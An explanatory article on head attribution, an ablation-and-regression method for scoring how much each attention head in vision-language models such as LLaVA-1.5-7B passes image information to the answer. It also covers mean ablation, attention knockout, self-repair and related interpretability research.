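# Head attribution: measuring how much each attention head contributes to a vision-language model's answer

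## Attention heads, image tokens and logits

Head attribution measures how much each attention head in a vision-language model contributes to the model's answer about an image. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates text in reply. An attention head is one of many parallel units in the model that copy information from some positions in the input to others. Suppose a model is asked for the main object in a photograph of a dog on a beach, and it answers "dog". Information about the dog had to move from the part of the input that holds the picture to the position where the model produces its answer, and attention heads are the only components that can move it there. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model, has 1,024 of them.

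Jinyeong Kim, Seil Kang and colleagues at Yonsei University proposed the method in a September 2025 preprint, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*. Roughly, they cut off a large random set of heads from the image and record how strongly the model still favours the answer "dog". They repeat this 10,000 times with different random sets, then fit a linear regression that gives every head a weight. The regression idea comes from Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), whose "component attribution" predicts a model's output when some of its parts are switched off, as a sum of one fixed score per part. What the weights measure depends on where the heads sit in the model.

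### One photograph through the model

A network called the vision encoder first turns the photograph into a list of vectors, each corresponding roughly to one small square of the picture. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 of these vectors, from a 24 by 24 grid. A small network called the projection then converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words, which produces the image tokens. "Token" here means a position in the input sequence together with its vector, so image tokens count as tokens even though they are not words.

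A tokenizer splits the prompt into text tokens (whole words or word fragments), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The model then joins the image and text vectors end to end. If there are $P_{\text{img}}$ image tokens and $P_{\text{txt}}$ text tokens, and every vector has length $d$, the language model receives a table with $P_{\text{img}} + P_{\text{txt}}$ rows and $d$ columns. It processes the image and text rows in the same way.

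That machinery is a decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture of language models. It is a stack of $L$ layers, and each layer contains $H$ attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Write $Z^{\ell-1}$ for the table of vectors that enters layer $\ell$. Leaving out a normalisation step, the layer does this:

$$\hat{Z}^{\ell} = Z^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}^{\ell,h}(Z^{\ell-1}), \qquad Z^{\ell} = \hat{Z}^{\ell} + \text{FFN}^{\ell}(\hat{Z}^{\ell})$$

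Each head computes a result from the incoming table and adds it to the table, and then the feed-forward network (FFN) does the same. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream and picture heads and FFNs as reading from it and writing to it. At the end of the last layer, the vector at each position is its starting vector plus everything the heads and FFNs added there.

Each head supplies a term in this sum, so it is natural to speak of a head's "contribution". But the terms depend on one another, which causes much of the difficulty in scoring heads. A head in layer 20 computes its output from a stream that already includes what the heads in earlier layers added, so changing an early head changes what many later ones do.

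Only the last position matters for the model's next word. The model takes the final vector there, $z^{L}$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = z^{L} W_U$$

The model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a raw logit of, say, 18 means little by itself. Kim and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary before recording any values, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommended in 2024. The recorded value for "dog" is then how far its logit is above the average.

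Head attribution records logits rather than probabilities because a probability cannot rise above 1. When the model already gives "dog" a probability near 1, a head can add a lot of support and barely change that probability, while the logit still rises. The logit is also nearly linear in the final residual stream, which suits a method that divides a total among many heads.

### Inside one attention head

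Take one text token, at position $i$, and one head in one layer. The head multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, which works as a description of what this position is looking for. It also computes a key and a value for each position in the sequence. Keys are what queries match against, and values are the content that the head will copy. The head's output at position $i$ is then

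$$a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\,[K_{\text{img}};K_{\text{txt}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = a_i\,[V_{\text{img}};V_{\text{txt}}]\,W_O$$

$K_{\text{img}}$ and $K_{\text{txt}}$ are the tables of keys for the image and text tokens, with one key per row. The semicolon stacks the first table on top of the second, and $\top$ transposes the result so that the multiplication gives one matching score per position. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a query or key, keeps the scores in a range where softmax works well. The mask $m$ adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which prevents a token from attending to those after it. Softmax converts the scores into attention weights $a_i$, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values in $V_{\text{img}}$ and $V_{\text{txt}}$. The output matrix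 $W_O$ then maps this average from $d_k$ entries to $d$, the length of a residual stream vector.

For example, suppose the scores for three positions are 2 for an image token on the dog, 1 for an image token on the sand and 0 for the word "object" in the question. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then writes a mixture of the three values, in these proportions, to position $i$.

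The same average splits into a part from the picture and a part from the text:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \in \text{img}} a_{ij} v_j \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{txt}} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value at position $j$. The first sum is everything this head brings from the image to this text token. Image-to-text information flow means all such transfers, across every head, layer and text position. Kim and colleagues set out to divide this flow among the heads.

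They describe the process as retrieval, which fits because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The image comes before the question in the sequence, so image tokens cannot use the question. The model therefore has to pick out the *main object*, rather than the weather or the colour of the sand, at text positions, through the queries computed there.

Head attribution is possible because the heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own output. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a researcher can therefore disable some heads while the others keep working.

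### Observation and intervention

The attention weights $a_i$ can be read directly from the model, but they may not show how much a head contributes to the answer. A head that puts most of its weight on the dog may not have contributed much information about the dog to the answer.

Early work on text-only models relied on this intuition. Clark and colleagues (2019), cited in Kadem and Zheng's review of how the field moved away from it, found heads that link a verb to its object ("baked" to "cake") or a pronoun to the person it refers to. Two papers from the same year challenged the inference that heavily weighted tokens are important. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing a high-attention token often changed little, while removing a low-attention one sometimes ruined the prediction. Both pairs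 studied mostly older recurrent text classifiers with attention added, so their results don't transfer automatically to a modern vision-language model. But the problem is general because, as the formula above shows, a weight measures only how much of a value the head copies, not whether that value holds anything useful or whether later layers use what the head writes.

A causal measurement needs an intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the model, lets the rest run as usual, and reads the output again. For example, Neo et al., in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, removed the image tokens that belong to the object in the picture, and the model's accuracy at identifying objects fell by more than 70%. This is direct evidence that the model relies on those positions, but it doesn't show how the information gets from there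 to the answer. Zhang (2025), in *Cross modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied this route by asking where in the model visual and linguistic information come together.

Head attribution makes finer-grained interventions, on individual heads. To switch off a head, Kim and colleagues replace what it receives from the image with an average over other images (a form of mean ablation). They then measure the logit of "dog" again. If the logit falls, the model was using what the switched-off heads contributed.

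Interventions measure an altered model, and Kadem and Zheng list two ways this can mislead. First, the altered state may be unlike any that occurs in normal operation, so that some of the damage comes from giving later layers unusual input rather than from the missing information. Second, later components may compensate for a missing head, so that a head the model normally uses appears not to matter. The choice of replacement affects the first problem, and the number of heads switched off at once affects the second.

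### The prompt, the images and the models

Kim and colleagues chose about the simplest task that still requires using the image. The prompt is "What is the main object in the image? Please answer with a single word." The photographs come from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and the main experiments use 200 that the model answers correctly. They exclude wrong answers because it makes no sense to ask which heads contributed to the answer "dog" if the model said "cat". These results therefore describe how the models succeed. They don't show whether the same heads are at work when a model names something that isn't in the picture, a common failure called object hallucination.

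A one-word answer makes the logit easier to compare between runs. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the model replied "The photo shows a brown dog", the logit of "dog" would reflect both the image and the five words before it ("a brown" narrows the options considerably without further information from the image). With some heads switched off, the model might produce a different sentence in which "dog" comes third or never appears. With a one-word answer, the first token the model generates is the answer, so the experimenter can run the model once over the prompt and compare the logit of "dog" at the last position with the same logit in every other run. If the tokenizer splits a name into pieces, this logit covers only the first piece.

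The task is narrow, and Kim and colleagues say they don't know how far their findings extend to reasoning or to locating objects.

They ran the method on ten models from four families:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7, 13 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7, 13 |
| InternVL2.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2, 7 |

All ten models have openly available weights, which the method requires because heads can't be switched off through a chat interface. The newest family, InternVL2.5, dates from December 2024, and all ten models are small compared with current commercial systems. Some of the models are also related. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, for instance, use the same underlying language model, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement between LLaVA and Qwen would be. Several side experiments cover only LLaVA-1.5-7B.

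### The name, and the standing of the paper

Many procedures give each attention head a score, and "head attribution" can also refer loosely to any of them. In an earlier paper, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), some of the same Yonsei researchers (Kang, Kim and colleagues) identified a handful of heads whose attention maps show where a described object is in an image. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (ICML 2026) scores heads by how they link a text description to an image region, and selects about 1.7 to 2.6% of all heads. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) select heads that specialise in a concept, and report that editing as few as 1% of them can suppress or strengthen that concept in the output. These scores measure different things and needn't agree. Here "head attribution" means only component attribution applied to attention heads' access to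 the image, with regression weights as the scores.

The paper that introduced head attribution was a spotlight paper at the NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability, according to co-author Seil Kang's publication list, which runs into 2026 (Kang, in *CV Seil Kang*). Another co-author, Junhyeok Kim, gives the same venue. Public listings don't show that the paper has passed review anywhere else. The computer-science bibliography dblp's *Jinyeong Kim* page, last updated in November 2025, lists it only as a preprint.

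Neither co-author mentions released code. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop told submitters that reviewers would evaluate papers for reproducibility, and it "strongly" encouraged public code but did not require it (*Reminder*, 2025). Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments would have to rebuild the method from the paper's appendix, which gives the formulas, the number of runs per image and the software library used for the regression.

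## How a head's access to the image is switched off

In head attribution, Kim and colleagues switch off a head's access to the image but leave the head running. They replace only the keys and values that the head gets from the image tokens with averages over other photographs.

They compute these averages once for each model. They run the model on 100 COCO photographs and, for each photograph, save every head's table of image keys and table of image values. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each table has 576 rows, one per image token, and 128 columns. Averaging a head's 100 key tables entry by entry gives $\bar{K}_{\text{img}}$, and averaging its value tables the same way gives $\bar{V}_{\text{img}}$.

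Then they run the photograph they want to study, such as the dog on the beach. Intact heads work as usual. At an ablated head, the computation for each text position $i$ becomes

$$a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\,[\bar{K}_{\text{img}};K_{\text{txt}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = a_i\,[\bar{V}_{\text{img}};V_{\text{txt}}]\,W_O$$

The formula for the query, the text keys, the text values and the output matrix stays the same. The attention weights depend on the keys, so the softmax has to run again, and the head may spread its attention differently over the averaged image than it did over the dog.

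### What stays intact

The substitution applies only where text tokens attend to image tokens. Image tokens still attend to one another through their original keys and values, and they can't attend to the question, so their hidden states in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B are the same as in an unmodified run. An intact head in layer 20 therefore has the same image keys and values however many earlier heads are switched off. Its query may differ, because the text token's hidden state lacks whatever the switched-off heads would have added.

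An ablated head can also still read text, some of which may already hold information about the image. Suppose a head in layer 14 copies "dog" content from the image to the word "object" in the question, and a head in layer 20 copies it from there to the last position. The layer-20 head can still do this when it is cut off from the image. The effect on the answer counts toward the score of the layer-14 head, because that head read the content from the image. A head's final score therefore measures only the part of its contribution that depends on its own access to the image.

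How much image information reaches the answer through the question's words depends on the task. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of images that had the same question but different answers. In the run on one image, they replaced the vectors at the question's words in every layer with those from the run on the other. When the model had to name an object in a natural photograph, 97% of its answers still followed the image tokens. When it had to say where one object was relative to another, 91% followed the replaced text vectors. Relays through the question's words therefore probably carry little for naming questions. For spatial questions they would carry most of the answer, and head attribution would give the heads no score for relaying it. Even naming shifted towards the text route when the prompt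 listed the possible answers.

Many studies ablate the whole head instead, most simply by setting its output to zero. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) multiplies a head's weight matrices by a factor ε. When ε is small, scaling the query or key matrix makes the attention nearly uniform, and scaling the value or output matrix makes the head's output nearly zero. Both approaches also disturb what the head does with text, so a head that carries only the instruction to answer with a single word could look important for seeing the dog.

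### Models with a varying number of image tokens

Averaging key tables entry by entry requires tables of the same size. LLaVA-1.5 always produces 576 image tokens, but in the other three families in the study, which make up eight of the ten models, the number can vary with the image's size or shape. The key tables for two images may then have different numbers of rows, and row 300 may correspond to the middle of one image and the edge of another. Kim and colleagues' description of the averaging doesn't cover this case.

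A similar problem comes up with text prompts of different lengths. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, average each position separately up to the length of the shortest prompt and use one pooled average for all later positions. Without pooling, the "average" at the last position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone and would identify it. Pooling suits images less well because each position in the sequence also corresponds to a place in the picture. Resizing every image to the same dimensions would avoid the problem but bypass the feature that lets these models handle different resolutions. Anyone repeating the experiments on these models has to choose an approach, and the choice could affect the scores.

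### Attention knockout

The older way to cut off a head's access is attention knockout. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They added minus infinity to the matching scores between the last position and the subject's tokens, so the softmax gave those tokens a weight of zero. The causal mask hides later tokens in the same way. They did this for all the heads in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. The probability of the right answer fell by up to 60% when the window covered the middle-to-upper layers.

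In a vision-language model, the same mask can hide the image from a single head. But attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight that the image loses goes to the text. If $A$ is the total weight that a head puts on the image, its weight on text token $j$ changes from $a_j$ to

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j}{1-A}$$

If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the image, 0.3 on the word "object" and 0.1 on the word "main", then after knockout "object" gets 0.75 and "main" gets 0.25. Knockout removes the image part of the output and makes the text part 2.5 times as large. For a head with 0.9 on the image, the text part grows tenfold. So knockout distorts the text part most in the heads that attend most to the image, which are often the heads a researcher wants to measure.

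Kim and colleagues describe knockout as equivalent to setting the image's attention weights and values to zero. That would be true if the zeroing happened after the softmax and left the text weights at 0.3 and 0.1. Masking before the softmax raises the remaining weights, as Salazar and colleagues point out. The harm this does depends on which text tokens receive the extra weight. Li and Janson note that heads may attend to the start-of-sequence token when nothing else gives a strong signal. Extra weight on that token adds no false information about the current prompt, because the token is the same in every prompt.

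The table compares the options for the head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the image. The figures for averaged keys are invented, because the real values depend on how well the averaged keys match the query.

| Intervention | Weight on image | Weight on text | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | Image part and text part |
| Attention knockout | 0 | 1.0 | Text part, 2.5 times as large |
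| Image weights set to zero after the softmax | 0 | 0.4 | Text part, unchanged |
| Whole output set to zero | – | – | Nothing |
| Averaged image keys and values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average image content, and text part 1.25 times as large |

Kim and colleagues write that their averages preserve "the natural attention distribution of the model", but this is only approximately true. The softmax takes the exponential of each matching score, and the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. So for a given query, the averaged keys receive no more unnormalised weight than the keys of the 100 photographs do on average, and usually less. The loss is greatest for a head whose keys match strongly in a different place in each photograph, because averaging flattens those peaks. Some weight still moves to the text, though usually far less than under knockout.

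### Zeros, averages and other photographs

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. "Deletion" is the loss of information the component carried. "Spoofing" is damage from what the replacement puts in, either because it makes the model treat the input as a different one, or because it conflicts with the other components and produces a combination that did not occur in training.

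They illustrate the difference with a model that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each answer a probability of one half. If the component instead gets its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one. Both interventions remove the same information, but the second does much more damage. Similarly, if an ablated head received a cat's keys and values, the logit of "dog" could fall because the dog was missing and fall further because of the cat.

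To measure how much of the damage comes from spoofing, Li and Janson use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage, and call this replacement optimal ablation. Like zeros, averages and values from a random other input, this constant carries no information about the current input, so they attribute any extra damage from those other replacements to spoofing. They tested all 156 components of GPT-2 small (144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks) on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as values from a random other input, and 33% as much as averages.

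Kim and colleagues cite this work as a reason to avoid zeros, and its results support them. Averages did less damage than zeros, and their ranking of the components was closer to the one from a carefully matched swap of names (a rank correlation of 0.83, against 0.59 for zeros). But even with averages, about two thirds of the measured damage for the median component came from the replacement itself. A small text model is weak evidence about LLaVA, where the proportion could be quite different, but there is little reason to expect it to be zero, because an average of 100 value vectors mixes dogs, buses and pizzas into a vector that probably no photograph would produce. Li and Janson show that a mean is a good substitute when the later computation is roughly linear, but can be an arbitrarily bad one when it isn't.

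Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those saved from a run on another real, carefully chosen input. They call mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Their example pairs a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden. Swapping activations between the two identifies the components that distinguish the leaders, but not those that only register that the answer is a country. Swapping between a dog photograph and a cat photograph would similarly identify the heads that distinguish dogs from cats, but not those that only signal that an animal is present. Averaging activations over 100 photographs makes the result depend less on the choice of a single replacement photograph, but the activations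 are less natural.

Nothing here settles which replacement is right, and the regression can't settle it either.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, note under the heading "Ablation is not removal" that setting a component to zero, or to anything else, leaves it in the network and shifts the activations that later components receive. Component attribution predicts the effect of that shift. A head's score therefore estimates the effect of a particular replacement, and a different replacement could give a different score. The score doesn't show how a model built without the head would behave. An accurate regression doesn't show that the replacement was a good one either, because a regression could predict the effects of a bad replacement just as accurately. Kim and colleagues' side experiments vary the prompt, the style of the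 images and the share of heads switched off, but not the replacement.

### From raw logits to π(x)

Each run gives a raw logit for the answer. Write $x$ for the on/off pattern, a list with a 1 for every intact head and a 0 for every ablated one. The adjusted logit is the answer's logit minus the average over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$s(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{dog}}(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}} \text{logit}_w(x)$$

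Kim and colleagues follow advice here from Heimersheim and Nanda, who support the subtraction only mildly. They call the plain logit "somewhat unprincipled" but say that it tends to work in practice and that centring the logits on zero can help. Their most trusted measure is the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

The adjusted logit and the logit difference can disagree. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logits of 100 animal words in a vocabulary of 32,000. The average logit rises by less than 0.01, so the adjusted logit of "dog" goes up by almost 2, while the difference between "dog" and "cat" doesn't change. The adjusted logit counts general evidence for an animal as support for "dog". That seems reasonable for an open question, which has no obvious wrong answer to compare with, but a head can then score high without recognising dogs. The choice of measure can also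 change which parts of a model look important. In experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a subject's name stood out much more when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Kim and colleagues then rescale the adjusted logit so that it is 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{s(x) - s(\mathbf{0})}{s(\mathbf{1}) - s(\mathbf{0})}$$

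With invented logits for the dog photograph, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | Raw logit of "dog" | Vocabulary average | Adjusted logit | π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads intact | 21.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 1 |
| Some heads ablated | 18.5 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 0.75 |
| All heads ablated | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

Access to this photograph raises the adjusted logit by 12, from 8 to 20. The partly ablated model retains 9 of those 12, a fraction of 0.75. This fraction isn't a probability. The model may still answer "dog" at 0.75 or at 0.4, depending on the logits of the other words.

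The rescaling fixes only the two endpoints, at 0 and 1, so π(x) can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that Kim and colleagues give for it. If some heads normally lower the logit for "dog", ablating them could raise the adjusted logit to 21, and π(x) would be about 1.08. The same change in π(x) also represents different logit changes in different photographs. A change of 0.1 is 1.2 logits here, but it would be 0.5 logits for a photograph whose endpoints were 5 logits apart.

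### What the zero point contains

With every head ablated, no text position in any layer receives information from the photograph, so the computation at the text positions depends only on the prompt and the stored averages. In a model with a fixed number of image tokens, the logits are then the same for every photograph, and the only thing that changes is which word's logit the experimenter reads.

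The adjusted logit of "dog" can still be well above zero in this state (it is 8 in the example) because the prompt asks for an object in one word, which already favours common nouns. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes a related effect in image captioning, where the model began to produce captions that relied heavily on generic language patterns once 50 heads were ablated. Head attribution subtracts the prompt's contribution to the logit before scoring any head.

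It also subtracts whatever the averaged image supplies. If a head conveys that the input is a photograph, or that something sits near the middle of the frame, the averages may convey much the same, so ablating the head changes little. A head gets no credit for information that all images share, even if the model needs it to answer. The scores measure what each head contributes about how this photograph differs from an average COCO photograph. If the 100 reference photographs had all shown dogs, the model would probably have favoured "dog" even when given the averages. The gap between the endpoints would have shrunk, and the scores would have reflected only what distinguishes this dog from other dogs.

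## Why switching off one head at a time misleads

The simplest way to use this intervention is to cut one head off from the image, leave all the others intact and see how far the normalised logit falls. Write $x_{\neg n}$ for the on/off pattern with a 0 for head $n$ and a 1 for every other head. The single-head ablation score of head $n$ is then

$$\Delta\pi_n = 1 - \pi(x_{\neg n})$$

A head scores 0 if cutting it off leaves the answer's logit unchanged, and 1 if cutting it off lowers the logit as much as cutting off every head. For the dog photograph in the worked example, where access to the image raised the logit by 12, a head scores 0.05 if cutting it off lowers the logit by 0.6. Scoring LLaVA-1.5-7B this way takes 1,024 runs per photograph, about a tenth as many as head attribution.

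Kim and colleagues first tried switching off one head at a time, which takes less computation. They expected the important heads to stand out, because other researchers had found heads with specialised roles. But in 80% of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They concluded that many heads share the transfer and that single-head scores may be unreliable, because other heads can make up for the one switched off.

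Single-head scores can be small and still be correct. If every head simply added its own share to the logit, every score would be exactly right, even though the 1,024 shares would average less than 0.001. A head with a 5% share would have about fifty times the average. The scores go wrong when heads interact, meaning that removing several together does more or less damage than the total from removing each one separately. Kim and colleagues plot the scores for several photographs but don't compare their sum with 1.

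### Two toy models

Suppose a model has only two heads, A and B. In one version, the model recognises the dog as long as at least one head can read the image. In the other version, it needs both heads to be able to read the image.

| | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| π with A and B intact | 1 | 1 |
| π with only A intact | 1 | 0 |
| π with only B intact | 1 | 0 |
| π with neither intact | 0 | 0 |
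| Single-head score of A | 0 | 1 |
| Single-head score of B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the scores | 0 | 2 |

Switching off both heads lowers π by 1 in either version. The single-head scores add up to 0 when either head is enough, and to 2 when the model needs both.

The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. It is $1 - (0 + 0) = 1$ where either head suffices, and $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$ where the model needs both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the effect of removing any set of heads into one term for each head, one for each pair, one for each triple and so on. Single-head ablation measures only the terms for individual heads. Measuring the rest directly is infeasible, because 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

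Both patterns could plausibly occur in a vision-language model. Two heads might each copy "dog" to the last position, where one copy is enough for a later feed-forward network. Each head would score 0 only if the later computation saturates, so that a second copy adds nothing. If the logit instead added up the two copies, removing one would halve the effect and each head would score 0.5.

If two heads work in sequence, the model needs both. A head in layer 14 might find where the main object is, and a head in layer 20 might use that location in its query to fetch what the object is. A real model can contain both sequential and redundant heads, and the errors they cause have opposite signs, so a sum close to 1 wouldn't prove that the individual scores were right.

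### Redundancy and self-repair

Heads A and B are redundant when either one suffices. B doesn't have to change when the experimenter switches off A, because it was already supplying enough information. In self-repair, by contrast, a later component changes its output because an earlier one is missing. For instance, a later head might write almost nothing about the dog in a normal run and begin to write "dog" only when the usual head is switched off.

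A redundant head and a dormant backup can both score near 0 when switched off alone. The redundant head contributes to the answer in the normal run, even if the model could give the same answer without it, whereas the dormant backup contributes nothing.

An experimenter can distinguish redundancy from self-repair by ablating a head while holding the other heads' outputs at their values from the intact run. If the answer stays the same, the other heads were already supplying what it needed, but if it now changes, they had been adjusting their outputs to make up for the missing head. Kim and colleagues suggest that single-head scores may fail because of self-repair, but they don't run this test, and the two papers they cite for self-repair studied text-only language models.

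### The earlier evidence from language models

A component's direct effect on the answer's logit is what it added to the final vector, multiplied by the answer's column of the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation held fixed. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how changing the component's output alters the logit through later components.

The total effect of ablating a component can be smaller than the component's direct effect, even though ablation may also break later components that depend on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this at most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that required factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, the direct effect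 of a later attention layer then increased. Late feed-forward networks, which had been lowering the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues show why these are separate mechanisms with the equation $y = x + f$, where $y$ is the output, $x$ is the contribution of the ablated component, and $f$ is the contribution of everything downstream. If $f = -x$, the downstream components cancel $x$, and $y$ is 0 with or without it. If $f$ is normally 0 but takes on the usual value of $x$ when $x$ is ablated, $y$ stays at its normal value. Ablation shows no effect in either case, although $x$ contributes nothing to the output in the first and produces all of it in the second.

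Their experiment removed entire layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, though usually not enough to restore the logit fully. The amount for a given head also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before.

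Part of the repair came from the normalisation step before the logits, which no one would describe as a backup. The step divides the final vector by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

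Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 20, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and the scale shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.4 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11, even though no other head or feed-forward network has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough figure. The mechanism works the same way for the variant of normalisation used in LLaMA, the model family that includes LLaVA-1.5's language model.

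They also give a reason to keep using single-head ablation. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in their scores leaves them at the top. This is a good argument when the aim is only to find those components and they stand out clearly. It is weaker for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where usually no head exceeds 5% and a moderate error could reorder many heads.

### Newer tests

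In July 2026, Gong and colleagues re-examined the best-documented case, GPT-2 small on the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson also used. Three heads, known as name movers, normally write the correct name. Ablating all three lowers the logit margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

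To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with the three name movers present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by ordinary single-head ablation and 50% for guessing. They also prove that a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a useless head, so no score computed only from those measurements in the intact model can always tell the two apart.

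Two of their controls help distinguish redundancy from self-repair. When they removed the name movers but froze the recovered heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, so those heads had to change their outputs to preserve the answer. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss disturbed the model about as much, the method no longer found the backups, so the response depended on which heads were missing rather than on damage in general.

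The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. They gave four language models true and false statements, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they moved it in steps from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured how much each downstream part contributed to the verdict at each step. A component that waits for a failure should stay flat and then rise. The contributions mostly followed a straight line:

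$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The signal's strength $\lambda$ runs from 1 in the normal model through 0, where nothing distinguishes true from false, to −1. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the downstream part opposes the signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 parts the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at three strengths also predicted those at two intermediate strengths well. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

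The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the evidence for a straight line covers only values between a statement and its opposite, and Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates that write words related to truth or falsity. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation. This makes normalisation an unlikely general explanation, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% from 2024, which is a share of a head's direct effect in a different task.

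Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier text) from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the opposition from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token the model already favours, fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. Once that opposition is gone, it can't offset any further loss, so the first and tenth removals aren't equivalent tests of a head.

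How to read a low score depends on which account is right. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "dog" and a later component always cancels 0.7 of it. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3, which is a fair measure of its net contribution. If a dormant backup had instead replaced 0.7 after the ablation, the score would still be 0.3, but it would badly understate what the head did in the normal run.

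All of these experiments removed or altered whole components in text models. In head attribution, later heads can still read the image after an earlier one is cut off, so there is plenty of opportunity for redundancy and self-repair. None of these papers measures how much of either occurs in this setting.

### Single heads and groups in vision-language models

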